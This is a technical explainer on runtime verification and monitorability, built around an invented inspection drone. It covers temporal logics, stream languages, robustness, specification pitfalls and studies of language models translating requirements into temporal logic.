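# Runtime verification and monitoring of autonomous systems: what monitors can and cannot guarantee

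## What a runtime monitor is and what its verdict means

Runtime verification is a method of checking a computer system while it runs. A program or device called a monitor observes what the system does step by step, compares it with a precise statement of what the system should do, and reports whether the two agree. Engineers use it on ordinary software, on hardware, and on machines such as drones and cars, in which software controls physical movement. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) restricts the term to detecting violations and treats responding to them as a separate task. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024) also includes the response, which steers the system into a safe state. The narrower definition is easier to start from because detecting a violation and preventing one require different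 capabilities.

An invented example makes the ideas easier to follow. A drone flies around an industrial site and photographs pipes and roofs when staff ask for an inspection. Its operator wants five things of it:

- P1: The drone never leaves the fence, a boundary on its digital map.
- P2: It stays below 120 m.
- P3: After a low-battery warning it lands within 60 seconds.
- P4: It eventually serves every inspection request.
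- P5: It does not take off before a self-test has passed.

### Traces, properties and verdicts

A monitor's only input is the trace, the sequence of events or measured values that the running system produces. For the drone, an event might be "request received" or "self-test passed", and a measured value might be the height, recorded ten times a second. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, count choosing what goes into the trace as part of writing the specification, since this choice limits which properties anyone can express. If the drone does not record battery warnings, no monitor can check P3.

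Theorists usually treat a trace as infinite, even though real machines eventually stop, because this lets them ask what might still happen after the part already observed. A monitor only ever observes a prefix, a finite beginning of the trace, and most of the field's difficulties come from having to judge the whole trace from that prefix.

A specification is a precise statement of which traces are acceptable. It often consists of several statements, each called a property. P1 to P5 together form the drone's specification. (Bartocci and colleagues use "property" for the set of acceptable traces and "specification" for the text that describes the set, but they concede that most authors do not distinguish the two.) Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The verdict here is satisfied, violated or inconclusive.

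### How monitoring differs from testing and model checking

Testing and model checking both take place before the drone goes into service. A tester picks situations, such as a flight in strong wind on a half-empty battery, puts the drone through them and compares the outcomes with the expected ones. The result covers only the runs the tester chose. In model checking, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the drone, and an algorithm searches all the model's runs for one that violates the property. The result covers every run of the model, but not necessarily every run of the drone. A monitor needs no model and covers only the run now taking place, which nobody selected in advance.

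Model checking is a much harder computational problem than monitoring. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two in terms of formal languages, which are sets of sequences. A model checker has to decide whether every sequence the system can produce belongs to the set of acceptable traces, while a monitor has to decide this for only one sequence. When nondeterministic finite automata (simple state machines that may have several possible next steps) describe the sets, the model checker's inclusion problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in a reasonable time on all large inputs. The monitor's membership problem is NLOGSPACE-complete and has efficient algorithms. State explosion also makes model checking harder: ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states.

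A second reason to watch the real system is that the model may be wrong. The implementation can behave a little differently from the model, and a proof may rest on assumptions about the surroundings that nobody can guarantee beforehand. If an engineer proves that the drone satisfies P1 as long as the wind stays under some limit, a monitor can check whether the wind does stay under it. As Bollig (2026) points out in *Runtime Verification*, a model may also contain runs that are impossible in reality, so a verdict over all its runs can mislead.

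Monitoring is closer to testing. Leucker and Schallhart call a monitor that stays in the finished product "testing forever", which makes it, in a certain sense, complete. It is complete only in that it checks every run that occurs, and it finds a fault while the drone is in the air over the site, when a tester might have found it earlier in the hangar.

### Where the field came from

People monitored running programs long before the method had a name. Goodloe and colleagues trace its roots to the monitoring of system logs in the 1970s and to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complicated one. Two American groups gave the practice a formal basis around 2000.

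One was at the University of Pennsylvania, where the Monitoring and Checking project (MaC) ran under a research grant from 1997 to 2002. As Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, proving safety and security properties in advance was difficult, while monitoring looked practical but lacked a theory. They began by observing that checking a mathematical program's answer often takes less work than producing it. Checking a matrix calculation is straightforward because mathematics defines the right answer. A program that keeps running and reacting to its surroundings has no such definition, so the group turned to model checking, which already had languages for specifying correct behaviour.

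The other group worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, Havelund and Rosu (2001) describe runtime verification as roughly a combination of testing and formal methods. Their colleagues had built model checkers that could handle Java programs with a few million states but failed on large ones. In a trial on 90,000 lines of C++ code for controlling a rover, Havelund and Rosu's tool found a potential deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other indefinitely) that testing had missed. The trial used a ready-made deadlock detector and no written specification, so it supports the value of analysing real runs more than the value of temporal logic.

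Both groups presented their tools at the first workshop on runtime verification, in Paris on 23 July 2001, according to the RV conference's awards page. The workshop became a yearly conference in 2010.

### The temporal operators

The language that both communities borrowed from model checking is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as *inside* (the drone is inside the fence), joins them with "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators about time:

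- G *p*, "always": *p* is true now and at every later step.
- F *p*, "at some time": *p* is true now or at some later step.
- X *p*, "next": *p* is true at the next step.
- *p* U *q*, "until": *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that.

P1 becomes G *inside*, and P2 has the same form. P4 becomes G(*request* → F *served*), which means that whenever a request arrives, the drone serves it at that step or a later one. None of the five properties needs X. That operator is fragile in practice because a single unrelated event recorded between the fault and the alarm violates G(*fault* → X *alarm*).

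The English sentence for P5 translates to ¬*takeoff* W *passed*, where W is the weak form of until. The formula ¬*takeoff* U *passed* is slightly too strong, because U requires the self-test to pass at some time. A drone that stays in its box forever would violate it, though the operator presumably wouldn't object to that. W drops the requirement that *passed* ever becomes true.

P3 depends on elapsed time, but plain LTL describes only the order of steps. Bollig defines a bounded operator, F with a limit *D*, which is true if *p* holds now or at one of the next *D* steps. If the drone records its state exactly ten times a second, 60 seconds is 600 steps. Other logics attach time intervals directly to the operators.

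### Safety, co-safety and liveness

How much a monitor can report depends on the kind of property it checks. Leucker and Schallhart make this precise with two notions from the computer scientists Kupferman and Vardi. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run after which every continuation violates the property, and a good prefix is one after which every continuation satisfies it.

Every violation of a safety property shows in some finite prefix of the trace. Formally, if *L* is the set of acceptable infinite traces, then every trace *w* outside *L* has a finite prefix *u* such that *uv* lies outside *L* for every continuation *v*. P1 is an example, because once the drone has crossed the fence, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

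If a trace satisfies a co-safety property, some finite prefix is enough to show it. Formally, every *w* in *L* has a finite prefix *u* such that *uv* is in *L* for every *v*. For example, "the drone lands at some time", F *landed*, is a co-safety property because nothing that happens after the first landing can make it false.

A liveness property is one that no finite prefix can permanently violate, because some continuation could still satisfy it. P4 is the example among the five, because however long a request has waited, the drone might serve it at the next step. The categories overlap, and F *landed* is also a liveness property.

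The table applies the definitions to the drone, for a monitor that sees every relevant event and has no other information.

| Property | Formula | Kind | When "violated" is possible | When "satisfied" is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | G *inside* | safety | at the first step outside the fence | never |
| P2 | G *below120* | safety | at the first step at or above 120 m | never |
| P3 | G(*warning* → F *landed*, within 60 s) | safety | when 60 s have passed after a warning without a landing | never |
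| P4 | G(*request* → F *served*) | liveness | never | never |
| P5 | ¬*takeoff* W *passed* | safety | at a take-off with no earlier pass | when the self-test passes before any take-off |

Without its deadline, P3 would become "after a warning the drone eventually lands". It would then have the same form as P4, and a monitor could never report a violation of it.

### Four claims that a verdict might support

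Leucker and Schallhart set two rules for verdicts. Impartiality means the monitor must not report "satisfied" or "violated" while some continuation could still lead to the opposite result. Anticipation means it must report a verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same result. Under these rules a conclusive verdict is permanent, because if every continuation of a prefix violates P1, then so does every continuation of any longer prefix that begins with it.

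The rules also explain why two verdicts are not enough. A monitor with only "true" and "false" would have to output "true" for P1 as long as the drone is inside the fence, although the drone may leave a second later. Havelund and Rosu did use two values when a program stopped, by treating the last state as if it repeated forever. This is a sensible reading of P1 for a drone that sits on its pad with the power off, but for P4 it turns any request still open at shutdown into a violation, even one that arrived a moment earlier. Havelund and Rosu warn that such an answer is not definite.

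Suppose now that the drone has been in the air for twenty minutes and a monitor has been checking it throughout. People who hear that "the monitor found no problem" may take it to mean any of several things, and four claims in particular are easy to confuse:

- This run has violated the property.
- This run has not violated the property so far.
- This run will not violate the property.
- No run can violate the property.

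An observer who has only the trace can establish that this run has violated P1, P2, P3 or P5, without a model of the drone or any assumption about the future. The monitor must be correct. In particular, it must report a violation only when there is one, a property that *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, by Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, calls detection soundness. The trace must also be accurate. If the position sensor is off by five metres, a verdict that is correct for the trace can be wrong about what the drone did.

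An observer can also tell that this run has not violated the property so far, which is what "inconclusive" means for P1 while the drone stays inside the fence. But for P4 this is uninformative, because it would also be true of a drone that had ignored every request for a year. To address this, Leucker and Schallhart split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true", when no request is waiting, and "presumably false", when one is. These verdicts are more informative, but they describe only the current state, and the next event can reverse them.

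From observation alone, a monitor can conclude that a run will never violate the property only after a good prefix. P5 has such prefixes, because once the self-test has passed with the drone still on the ground, nothing that follows can violate it. P1 has none, however long the drone stays inside the fence. Knowledge of the system can allow the monitor to conclude more. In Bollig's treatment, the observer considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows, and monitoring without a model is the special case in which every continuation is possible. If the model of the drone includes a lock that permanently stops the motors after the final landing, then a locked drone inside the fence will satisfy P1, and the monitor can report this. That verdict depends on the model being accurate, and it is wrong if a technician can release the lock.

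Observation cannot establish that no run can violate the property, unless the property is so weak that every conceivable trace satisfies it. The claim also covers runs that have not happened and may never happen, so supporting it takes a proof or a model checker, with a model that matches the real drone. A single flight across the fence disproves the claim, but ten thousand flights inside it show only that the drone has not crossed it so far.

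## Writing the specification

A pilot can understand the rule "it stays below 120 m", but a program cannot check it until someone decides whether height is measured from the take-off pad, sea level or the ground beneath the drone, which sensor measures it, and whether a single reading of 120.2 m breaks the rule. On a sloping site, the choice of reference point alone can shift the limit by tens of metres. Once the operator has settled such questions, an engineer can write the rule in one of several formal languages, which differ in what they can express.

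### Choosing a language

Formulas in linear temporal logic, or LTL, are short, and an engineer can use a model checker to check a formula against a model of the drone and then monitor the same formula in flight. LTL suits P4 and P5, in which only the order of events matters, but it handles deadlines badly because it can only count steps. A software update that doubles the drone's recording rate would cut the 60 seconds in P3 to 30, even if the formula stayed the same.

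Metric temporal logic (MTL) avoids this by attaching a time interval to each operator. F[0,60] *landed* means that the drone lands within the next 60 seconds, however often it records its state. P3 becomes G(*warning* → F[0,60] *landed*). *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) treats LTL as the special case in which every interval runs from zero to infinity.

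In both logics the basic statements are either true or false, so another program must compare the height with 120 m before the monitor receives *below120*. A reviewer who reads G *below120* cannot tell whether that program used metres or feet. Signal temporal logic, or STL, moves the comparison into the formula. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) uses a version in which every basic statement compares a function of the measured values with zero. P2 becomes G(120 − *h* > 0), where *h* is the height in metres, and P1 becomes G(*d* > 0), where *d* is the distance to the nearest point of the fence, counted as positive inside and negative outside. As Donzé and Maler acknowledge, a formula in the basic form of STL cannot combine values from different times before comparing them with a threshold, which a rule such as "the drone never climbs more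 than 3 m between two readings" requires.

Stream languages can express that rule easily. A specification in such a language is a set of equations that compute new sequences of values, called streams, from the sequences the drone supplies. Lola was the first of these languages, and RTLola is its extension to real time. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain the three kinds of stream in RTLola: inputs carry raw data, outputs carry computed values, and triggers raise an alarm when a condition becomes true. In this notation, P5 takes four lines:

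```
input takeoff: Bool
input passed: Bool
output tested: Bool := passed || tested.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: false)
trigger takeoff && !tested "Take-off without a self-test"
```

The third line makes *tested* true if the self-test passes now or *tested* was true one step earlier. The first step has no earlier value, so the equation uses "false". The fourth line raises the alarm if the drone takes off while *tested* is false.

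An equation may refer to a stream's past, as the third line does, but RTLola rejects specifications in which a stream's present value depends on itself. The largest step back determines how many old values the monitor has to store, which here is one, so an engineer knows before the flight whether the monitor fits into the drone's memory. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues ran such checks on a specification for the German Aerospace Center's unmanned aircraft before translating it into a monitor on a reconfigurable chip. An earlier case study on the same aircraft, *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), found that the equation style worked in a real engineering project and that using the same specifications in every context made them more attractive.

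*Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*, by Perez, Goodloe and Dedden, describes NASA's counterpart, Copilot. It samples the system's values and translates stream equations into C code or chip designs, and NASA has flown the resulting monitors. According to the project's website, Copilot also supports LTL and MTL, so an engineer can combine these logics with stream equations.

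The main argument against plain stream equations is that they describe how to compute a verdict, while a formula describes what should be true. For P3, the engineer would have to build a counter that starts at the warning, advances with time and resets at the landing. Each of these parts can contain a mistake, and the operator will find F[0,60] *landed* easier to review. A reasonable choice for the drone is therefore a mixture:

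| Property | Language | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | STL | G(*d* > 0) |
| P2 | STL | G(120 − *h* > 0) |
| P3 | MTL | G(*warning* → F[0,60] *landed*) |
| P4 | LTL | G(*request* → F *served*) |
| P5 | RTLola | alarm if *takeoff* occurs while *tested* is false |

### Robustness: by how much a signal satisfies a property

A drone that peaks at 60 m and one that peaks at 119.9 m both stay below the limit, although a gust could push the second one over it. STL can capture this difference by giving each signal a number called robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the property and negative if the signal violates it.

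Fainekos and Pappas start from a geometric idea. They define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any time. The robustness degree of a signal is then its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, so it measures how large a disturbance the verdict can survive. Searching through all possible signals for the nearest one would be impractical, so they compute an estimate from the structure of the formula. Donzé and Maler use the same rules. If φ and ψ stand for any formulas and ρ for robustness, the rules are:

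- For a comparison *f* > 0, ρ is the current value of *f*.
- For "not φ", ρ is −ρ(φ).
- For "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- For "always φ", ρ is the smallest value that ρ(φ) takes in the interval.
- For "φ at some time", ρ is the largest value that ρ(φ) takes in the interval.

The last two rules follow from each other because "always φ" means "it is not the case that, at some time, not φ", and the two negations turn the largest value into the smallest.

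Suppose the drone measures heights of 110, 114, 117 and 113 m, and a roof photograph requires it to be above 115 m at some time during these readings.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height *h* | 110 | 114 | 117 | 113 | |
| "Always below 120 m": 120 − *h* | 10 | 6 | 3 | 7 | smallest: 3 |
| "At some time above 115 m": *h* − 115 | −5 | −1 | 2 | −2 | largest: 2 |

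The robustness of P2 over these readings is 3 m, the smallest distance to the limit. The robustness of both requirements together is 2 m, the smaller of 3 and 2. Donzé and Maler's first theorem, a reformulation of a result by Fainekos and Pappas, guarantees that the verdict stays the same if every value changes by less than the robustness. An altimeter error of less than 3 m therefore could not have changed the verdict on P2 for these four readings. If a fifth reading were 121 m, the robustness of P2 would drop to −1 m, meaning that P2 would be violated by 1 m.

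During a flight, the 3 m margin is only the smallest so far. Later readings can lower it but never raise it, so the verdict on P2 remains inconclusive even when the margin is large.

The computed number is a cautious estimate because it can be smaller than the true degree. For example, no disturbance can make the requirement "the height is at most 120 m or at least 120 m" false. But at a height of 117 m the computed number is only 3, because the rule for "or" takes the larger of the two parts' values.

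Other weaknesses matter more in practice. Combining a margin of 3 m in height with a margin of 5 percentage points in battery charge yields 3, which has no clear meaning unless the engineer first converts both to a common scale. The value also depends on a single moment, so a drone that touches 117 m once gets the same value as one that hovers there all day. A margin in metres is of little use for deadlines, so Donzé and Maler add a measure of time robustness, which indicates how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. A drone that must land within 60 seconds of a battery warning and lands after 59 has one second to spare.

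### How a specification goes wrong

A monitor can implement its formula perfectly and still be useless because the formula is wrong. The drone's five properties could be written incorrectly in several ways.

P3 requires something of the drone only after a battery warning. Suppose a technician installs a new type of battery that reports its charge in another format, and the warning never appears in the trace. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so every flight satisfies P3, even one in which the battery runs out and the drone crashes. Logicians say that such a rule holds vacuously. One defence is to count how often the condition becomes true, since 200 flights without a battery warning would be suspicious. Another is to add a property that checks the warning itself, such as G(*charge* < 20% → *warning*).

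P4 has a different defect. It gives no deadline, so a monitor can never report a violation. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, examine what changes when a monitor measures the response time instead. One slow response refutes the claim "no response ever takes longer than an hour", but a monitor can never refute a claim about the average response time over an infinite trace, because later responses can always raise or lower the average. The drone's operator would do best to add the deadline to the formula, for example G(*request* → F[0,3600] *served*). This turns P4 into a safety property, but only the operator can say whether an hour is right and whether the clock should keep running during a storm.

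A correct formula can refer to an event that nobody records. Perez and colleagues therefore list "identify the trace to be captured" as a separate step between writing the property and generating the monitor. The effect of a missing event depends on its role in the formula. If a technician runs the self-test from a laptop and only the laptop stores the result, the monitor for P5 never receives *passed* and raises a false alarm at the first take-off, which the staff will notice at once. If the missing event is a condition, like the battery warning in P3, the rule holds trivially and the staff may never notice the problem.

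The hardest error to find is a rule that the drone can obey while still causing the harm the rule was meant to prevent. P3 is meant to stop the drone from running out of battery and falling on someone. But the drone could land 40 seconds after the warning, take off again ten seconds later to finish its round, and crash. It would still satisfy P3, because it landed within 60 seconds. A better version requires it to stay on the ground until someone has charged the battery: G(*warning* → F[0,60](*grounded* W *charged*)). P5 has a similar flaw. If the trace continues from one flight to the next, a single self-test passed in January permits every take-off for the rest of the year. To require a fresh test before each flight, the engineer has to reset *tested* at every landing.

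A single word can cause such a problem. In P3, *landed* could mean the event of touching down or the state of being on the ground. If it means the event, a drone already on its pad when the warning arrives has to take off and land again to satisfy the rule.

### Translating requirements with language models

The people who know what a drone should do can usually write English but not temporal logic. One way to help them is to have them write in a structured form of English, which FRET, a NASA tool, translates into metric temporal logic. Perez's *Runtime Verification with Copilot and Ogma* describes a toolchain that turns structured requirements into C code for monitors. Neither approach needs a language model, but Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) point out in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that engineers have to learn the permitted templates and the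 cases in which they fail. They tested whether language models can translate ordinary sentences instead.

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven software specification documents and had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate each one into a formula. Each model translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, with two worked examples in the prompt. Newcomb and Ochoa checked all 450 formulas by hand and found about three quarters correct, ranging from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Depending on the model, at least one of the five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but this helps only a user who can recognise the correct one.

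Most of the errors were in meaning. The researchers counted 32 cases in which a formula left out part of the requirement, 29 in which a basic statement was badly formulated, and 23 in which the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. They found incorrect syntax only twice, so a syntax checker would have caught almost none of the errors.

Only 17% of attempts correctly formalized one requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula stated that the override is permitted if neither condition holds. This places no constraint on the override when either condition does hold, because the "if" part is then false. The same mistake on the drone would turn "take-off is allowed except in strong wind" into G(¬*strongwind* → *allowed*), when the operator needs G(*strongwind* → ¬*allowed*).

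These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 requirements. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) had seven Qwen models translate 500 expert-written requirements for cars, drones, smart homes and automated guided vehicles into STL. The best model got 89% right in one attempt. They argue that better models alone will not eliminate the remaining errors, because people leave out information that no translator can recover. Of the 500 requirements, 43 lacked something necessary, such as a threshold, a time limit or a triggering condition.

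They therefore added a feedback loop. A program restates each formula in English without access to the original requirement, so the requirement's wording cannot hide a mistake in the formula. A judge built from language models compares the restatement with what the author meant and either accepts the formula or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. With this loop, the judge accepted 98.0% to 99.2% of formulas from the four strongest models. Accepted formulas are not necessarily correct, but experts who reviewed 634 of them confirmed 629.

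A more serious limitation is that the judge had the experts' completed version of each incomplete requirement. That version included the missing deadline, which the operator has to supply in real use. Ye and Yin also ran sessions with human participants, who accepted a formula from the four larger models in 154 of 160 sessions. Ye and Yin do not report how many of those formulas were correct.

The loop also depends on careful review. When Ye and Yin gave the judge a 10% false-acceptance rate, one small model's apparent success rate rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. The strongest model lost only about two percentage points because it proposed fewer wrong formulas. A hurried engineer who approves whatever looks plausible would probably have a similar effect.

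Several studies found that models attach a time limit to the wrong part of a sentence. For P3, such an error would produce G[0,60](*warning* → *landed*), which requires the drone to be on the ground during any warning in the first minute of the trace and requires nothing after that. In a small test, *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT to list the possible readings of five ambiguous sentences. Of its 14 formulas, 11 matched a valid reading, and misplaced time limits were the main failure. In one example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, a model treated "unless" as a simple "not" when it meant "until a condition occurs".

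Software can do part of the review. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a translator that restates its formula in English, scores how well this agrees with the requirement, and returns nothing if the score is too poor. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want every generated specification checked for syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, a traceable link to the original requirement, and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, would let language models propose specifications but insists that formal methods generate the monitor.

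People still have to supply missing numbers, choose between readings of an ambiguous sentence, and look closely at every "if … then". Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a human check for complex implications and for rules that give different users different rights. An operator who cannot read formulas can judge short example flights instead. Suppose the drone receives a battery warning in the tenth minute and never lands. The operator will say that the monitor should report a violation, but G[0,60](*warning* → *landed*) accepts the flight, which reveals that the formula's time limit is misplaced.

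Such a review can correct existing rules, but a monitor guarantees nothing about what its specification leaves out. None of the five properties covers collisions. If the drone passes its self-test, takes off with a full battery and hits a crane inside the fence at a height of 80 m, even a perfect monitor would report no violation at that moment. Someone who knows that the site has cranes has to supply the missing rule.

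## Deciding whether a property can be monitored at all

A monitor for P4, "it eventually serves every inspection request", reports "inconclusive" forever, even if the formula and the program are both correct. An engineer can find this out before writing any code. Pnueli and Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006 to separate such properties from those worth monitoring. Other researchers have since proposed rival definitions, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, shows that a property can be monitorable under one definition but not another.

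### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

After a good prefix, every continuation satisfies the property, and after a bad prefix, every continuation violates it. All other prefixes are inconclusive, but some can still lead to a conclusive verdict. When the drone has been inside the fence for ten minutes, the monitor for P1 reports "inconclusive", but it would report a violation if the drone crossed the fence in the next second. Other properties have inconclusive prefixes that no extension, however long, can turn into a good or bad prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call these prefixes ugly. A monitor that has read an ugly prefix reports "inconclusive" forever. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time for Timed Monitorability* that a user who sees "inconclusive" cannot tell whether a conclusive verdict is still possible.

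A property is strongly monitorable if every finite prefix *u* has a finite continuation *v* such that *uv* is good or bad, which means that the property has no ugly prefixes. It is weakly monitorable if at least one finite prefix is good or bad. "Monitorable" on its own usually means strongly monitorable.

The difference matters for a rule such as "if the drone starts the day in patrol mode, it returns to the gate again and again", written *patrol* → G F *gate*. If the drone starts in another mode, the "if" part is false and the monitor reports "satisfied" at the first step. If it starts in patrol mode, the monitor never reaches a verdict, because at any point the drone could still keep returning to the gate or never go there again. The rule is therefore weakly but not strongly monitorable.

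### Why P1 passes and P4 fails

Every safety property is monitorable. The proof shows that every finite prefix of a trace has a continuation that leads to a conclusive verdict.

1. If every continuation of *u* satisfies the property, then *u* is already a good prefix.
2. Otherwise, some infinite continuation *w* makes the whole trace *uw* violate the property.
3. Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite prefix, so *uw* has a bad prefix *x*.
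4. If *x* is no longer than *u*, then *u* itself is bad, because every continuation of *u* also continues *x*. If *x* is longer, the run can continue from *u* to *x*, where the monitor reports the violation.

For P1, *w* can be any flight that leaves the fence, and *x* ends at the first step outside it. The same proof works for co-safety properties if we swap "satisfies" and "violates" and replace "bad" with "good".

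P4 fails even the weak test. After any prefix, including the empty one, the drone could serve every waiting request and receive no more, which would satisfy P4. It could also receive a new request and never serve anything again, which would violate P4. P4 therefore has no good or bad prefixes, so a monitor can never reach a verdict on it.

The table gives Bollig's classification of six formulas, where ∨ means "or". The last column lists the conclusive verdicts a monitor can report.

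| Formula | Example | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G *p* | it is always inside the fence | yes | no | yes | violated |
| F *p* | it lands at some time | no | yes | yes | satisfied |
| G F *p* | it returns to its pad again and again | no | no | no | none |
| F G *p* | from some time on, it stays in its box for good | no | no | no | none |
| *p* U *r* | it stays on the ground until the self-test passes, and the test does pass | no | yes | yes | both |
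| F *p* ∨ G *r* | it lands at some time, or it keeps radio contact forever | no | no | yes | satisfied |

The last formula is monitorable because the drone can always land, and landing makes the formula permanently true. It is not a safety property. A drone that loses radio contact and never lands violates it, but no finite prefix is enough to establish the violation, since the drone might still land. The formula is also not a co-safety property, because a drone that keeps radio contact forever without landing satisfies it, but no finite prefix is enough to establish that.

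Combining finitely many monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove this in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and have checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. They also show that an infinite combination may not be monitorable. "The drone lands at least once", "at least twice", "at least three times" and so on are each monitorable, but together they require infinitely many landings, which is the non-monitorable property G F *p*. For weakly monitorable properties, however, joining just two with "and" can produce a property that has no good or bad prefix.

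### What monitorability does not promise

P1 is monitorable, although its monitor can report a violation but never confirm that the property holds on an unending run. The definition requires only that some conclusive verdict stays possible, so a property can be monitorable even if one of the two verdicts can never occur.

A monitor may also never report a verdict, even though one remains possible at every moment. If a drone circles forever, the monitor for F *landed* never reads an ugly prefix, because the drone could still land at any time. The monitor never reports a violation either, because no finite trace can show that the drone will never land. The combined formula F *p* ∨ G *r* has the same weakness, and here the operator would probably care about the missing verdict. If the drone loses radio contact and then never lands, it violates a monitorable property, and the monitor stays silent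 for the whole flight.

Amjad and colleagues call a trace unmonitorable if none of its finite prefixes is good or bad. A monitorable property may have many such traces, as long as no prefix makes one inevitable. They call a property strongly monitorable only if it has no unmonitorable traces, which is stricter than the usual meaning of the term. Only properties that are both safety and co-safety properties qualify, such as "the tenth recorded height is below 50 m", which the tenth reading settles.

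Joining properties can hide an unmonitorable one. Suppose the operator joins P1 and P4 with "and" in a single formula. This formula is monitorable because from every prefix the drone can cross the fence, which violates the whole formula. Its monitor will catch the crossing but will never report a neglected request. An engineer who tests only the whole formula will find it monitorable and may conclude that the monitor covers both parts. Aceto and colleagues discuss a property of the same kind, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", whose monitor can report a failure but cannot report that success never comes. Testing each of the drone's five properties separately is safer.

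The definition also ignores how likely a continuation is, so one possible continuation with a conclusive verdict is enough to satisfy it, even if that continuation would occur once in a million flights. A monitor for a safety property reports the violation when it happens, which may be too late to prevent it.

### What the check costs

For short formulas, the two arguments about P1 and P4 are usually enough. For longer ones, an algorithm can do the work on the monitor's state diagram, in which each state carries a verdict and each arrow stands for an event:

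1. Mark every state with the verdict "satisfied" or "violated".
2. Follow the arrows backwards and mark every state from which the monitor can reach a marked one.
3. Look at the states without a mark. A monitor that enters one of them has read an ugly prefix.

The property is strongly monitorable if every state the monitor can reach is marked, and weakly monitorable if the starting state is marked. The diagram for P1 needs two states, "inside so far" and "violated", with an arrow from the first to the second. The diagram for P4 needs only one state, which has the verdict "inconclusive", and every arrow leads back to it.

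Following the arrows takes little time, but the diagram can be exponentially larger than the text from which an algorithm builds it. Bollig reports results by Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz on properties written as Büchi automata, which are state machines that accept an infinite trace if they can visit certain states infinitely often while reading it. Deciding whether such a property is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, as is the model checker's inclusion problem. For LTL formulas about the future, the question is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as difficult, and the best upper bound Bollig gives is EXPSPACE, which allows an algorithm memory exponential in the length of the formula. These bounds describe the worst case, and the drone's formulas contain only a handful of operators each. An engineer also has to run the check only once, before the flight.

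### Properties with clocks

Many rules for machines contain times in seconds, such as the 60 seconds in the drone's P3. Grosen and colleagues mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. They suggest that monitoring this rule might have saved lives.

Theorists describe such properties with timed automata, state machines that can also reset clocks and compare them with whole numbers. Whether an algorithm can decide monitorability depends on whether the automaton is deterministic. A deterministic automaton has exactly one possible run on each trace (once the engineer has added any missing steps), while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts the trace if any of them succeeds. Grosen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide strong or weak monitorability for all nondeterministic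 timed Büchi automata. Both questions are decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata, which accept a trace according to the exact set of states they visit infinitely often.

Alur and Dill had shown that it is undecidable whether a nondeterministic timed automaton accepts every finite trace. Grosen and colleagues use this to prove the negative result for strong monitorability. From such an automaton, they build a new property with an added event, #. If the automaton accepts the events before the first #, the property allows anything afterwards. If it does not, the property requires # to occur infinitely often, which no finite observation can settle. The property therefore has an ugly prefix exactly when the automaton fails to accept some finite trace. An algorithm for deciding strong monitorability would also decide whether the automaton accepts every finite trace, so no such algorithm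 exists.

Deterministic automata avoid this difficulty because they are easy to negate. An algorithm finds the states where "violated" is certain by looking for states from which the automaton accepts nothing. It finds the states where "satisfied" is certain by doing the same with an automaton for the opposite property. For a deterministic timed Muller automaton, it builds this second automaton by swapping the accepted and rejected sets of states. It can then work backwards as in the untimed case, using ranges of clock values instead of individual values. The first published version of this proof contained an incorrect test for strong monitorability, which Grosen and colleagues have since corrected.

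P3 is an easy case because a deterministic automaton with one clock can express it. The automaton starts the clock at the first warning that has not yet led to a landing and checks it against 60. In Bollig's timed logic, every rule of the form "always ψ" is also monitorable if ψ refers only to the present and the past. An engineer could thus rewrite P3 as "at no time has a warning gone more than 60 seconds without a landing" and know that it is monitorable without running the algorithm. Bollig leaves open whether monitorability is decidable for timed formulas that also refer to the future.

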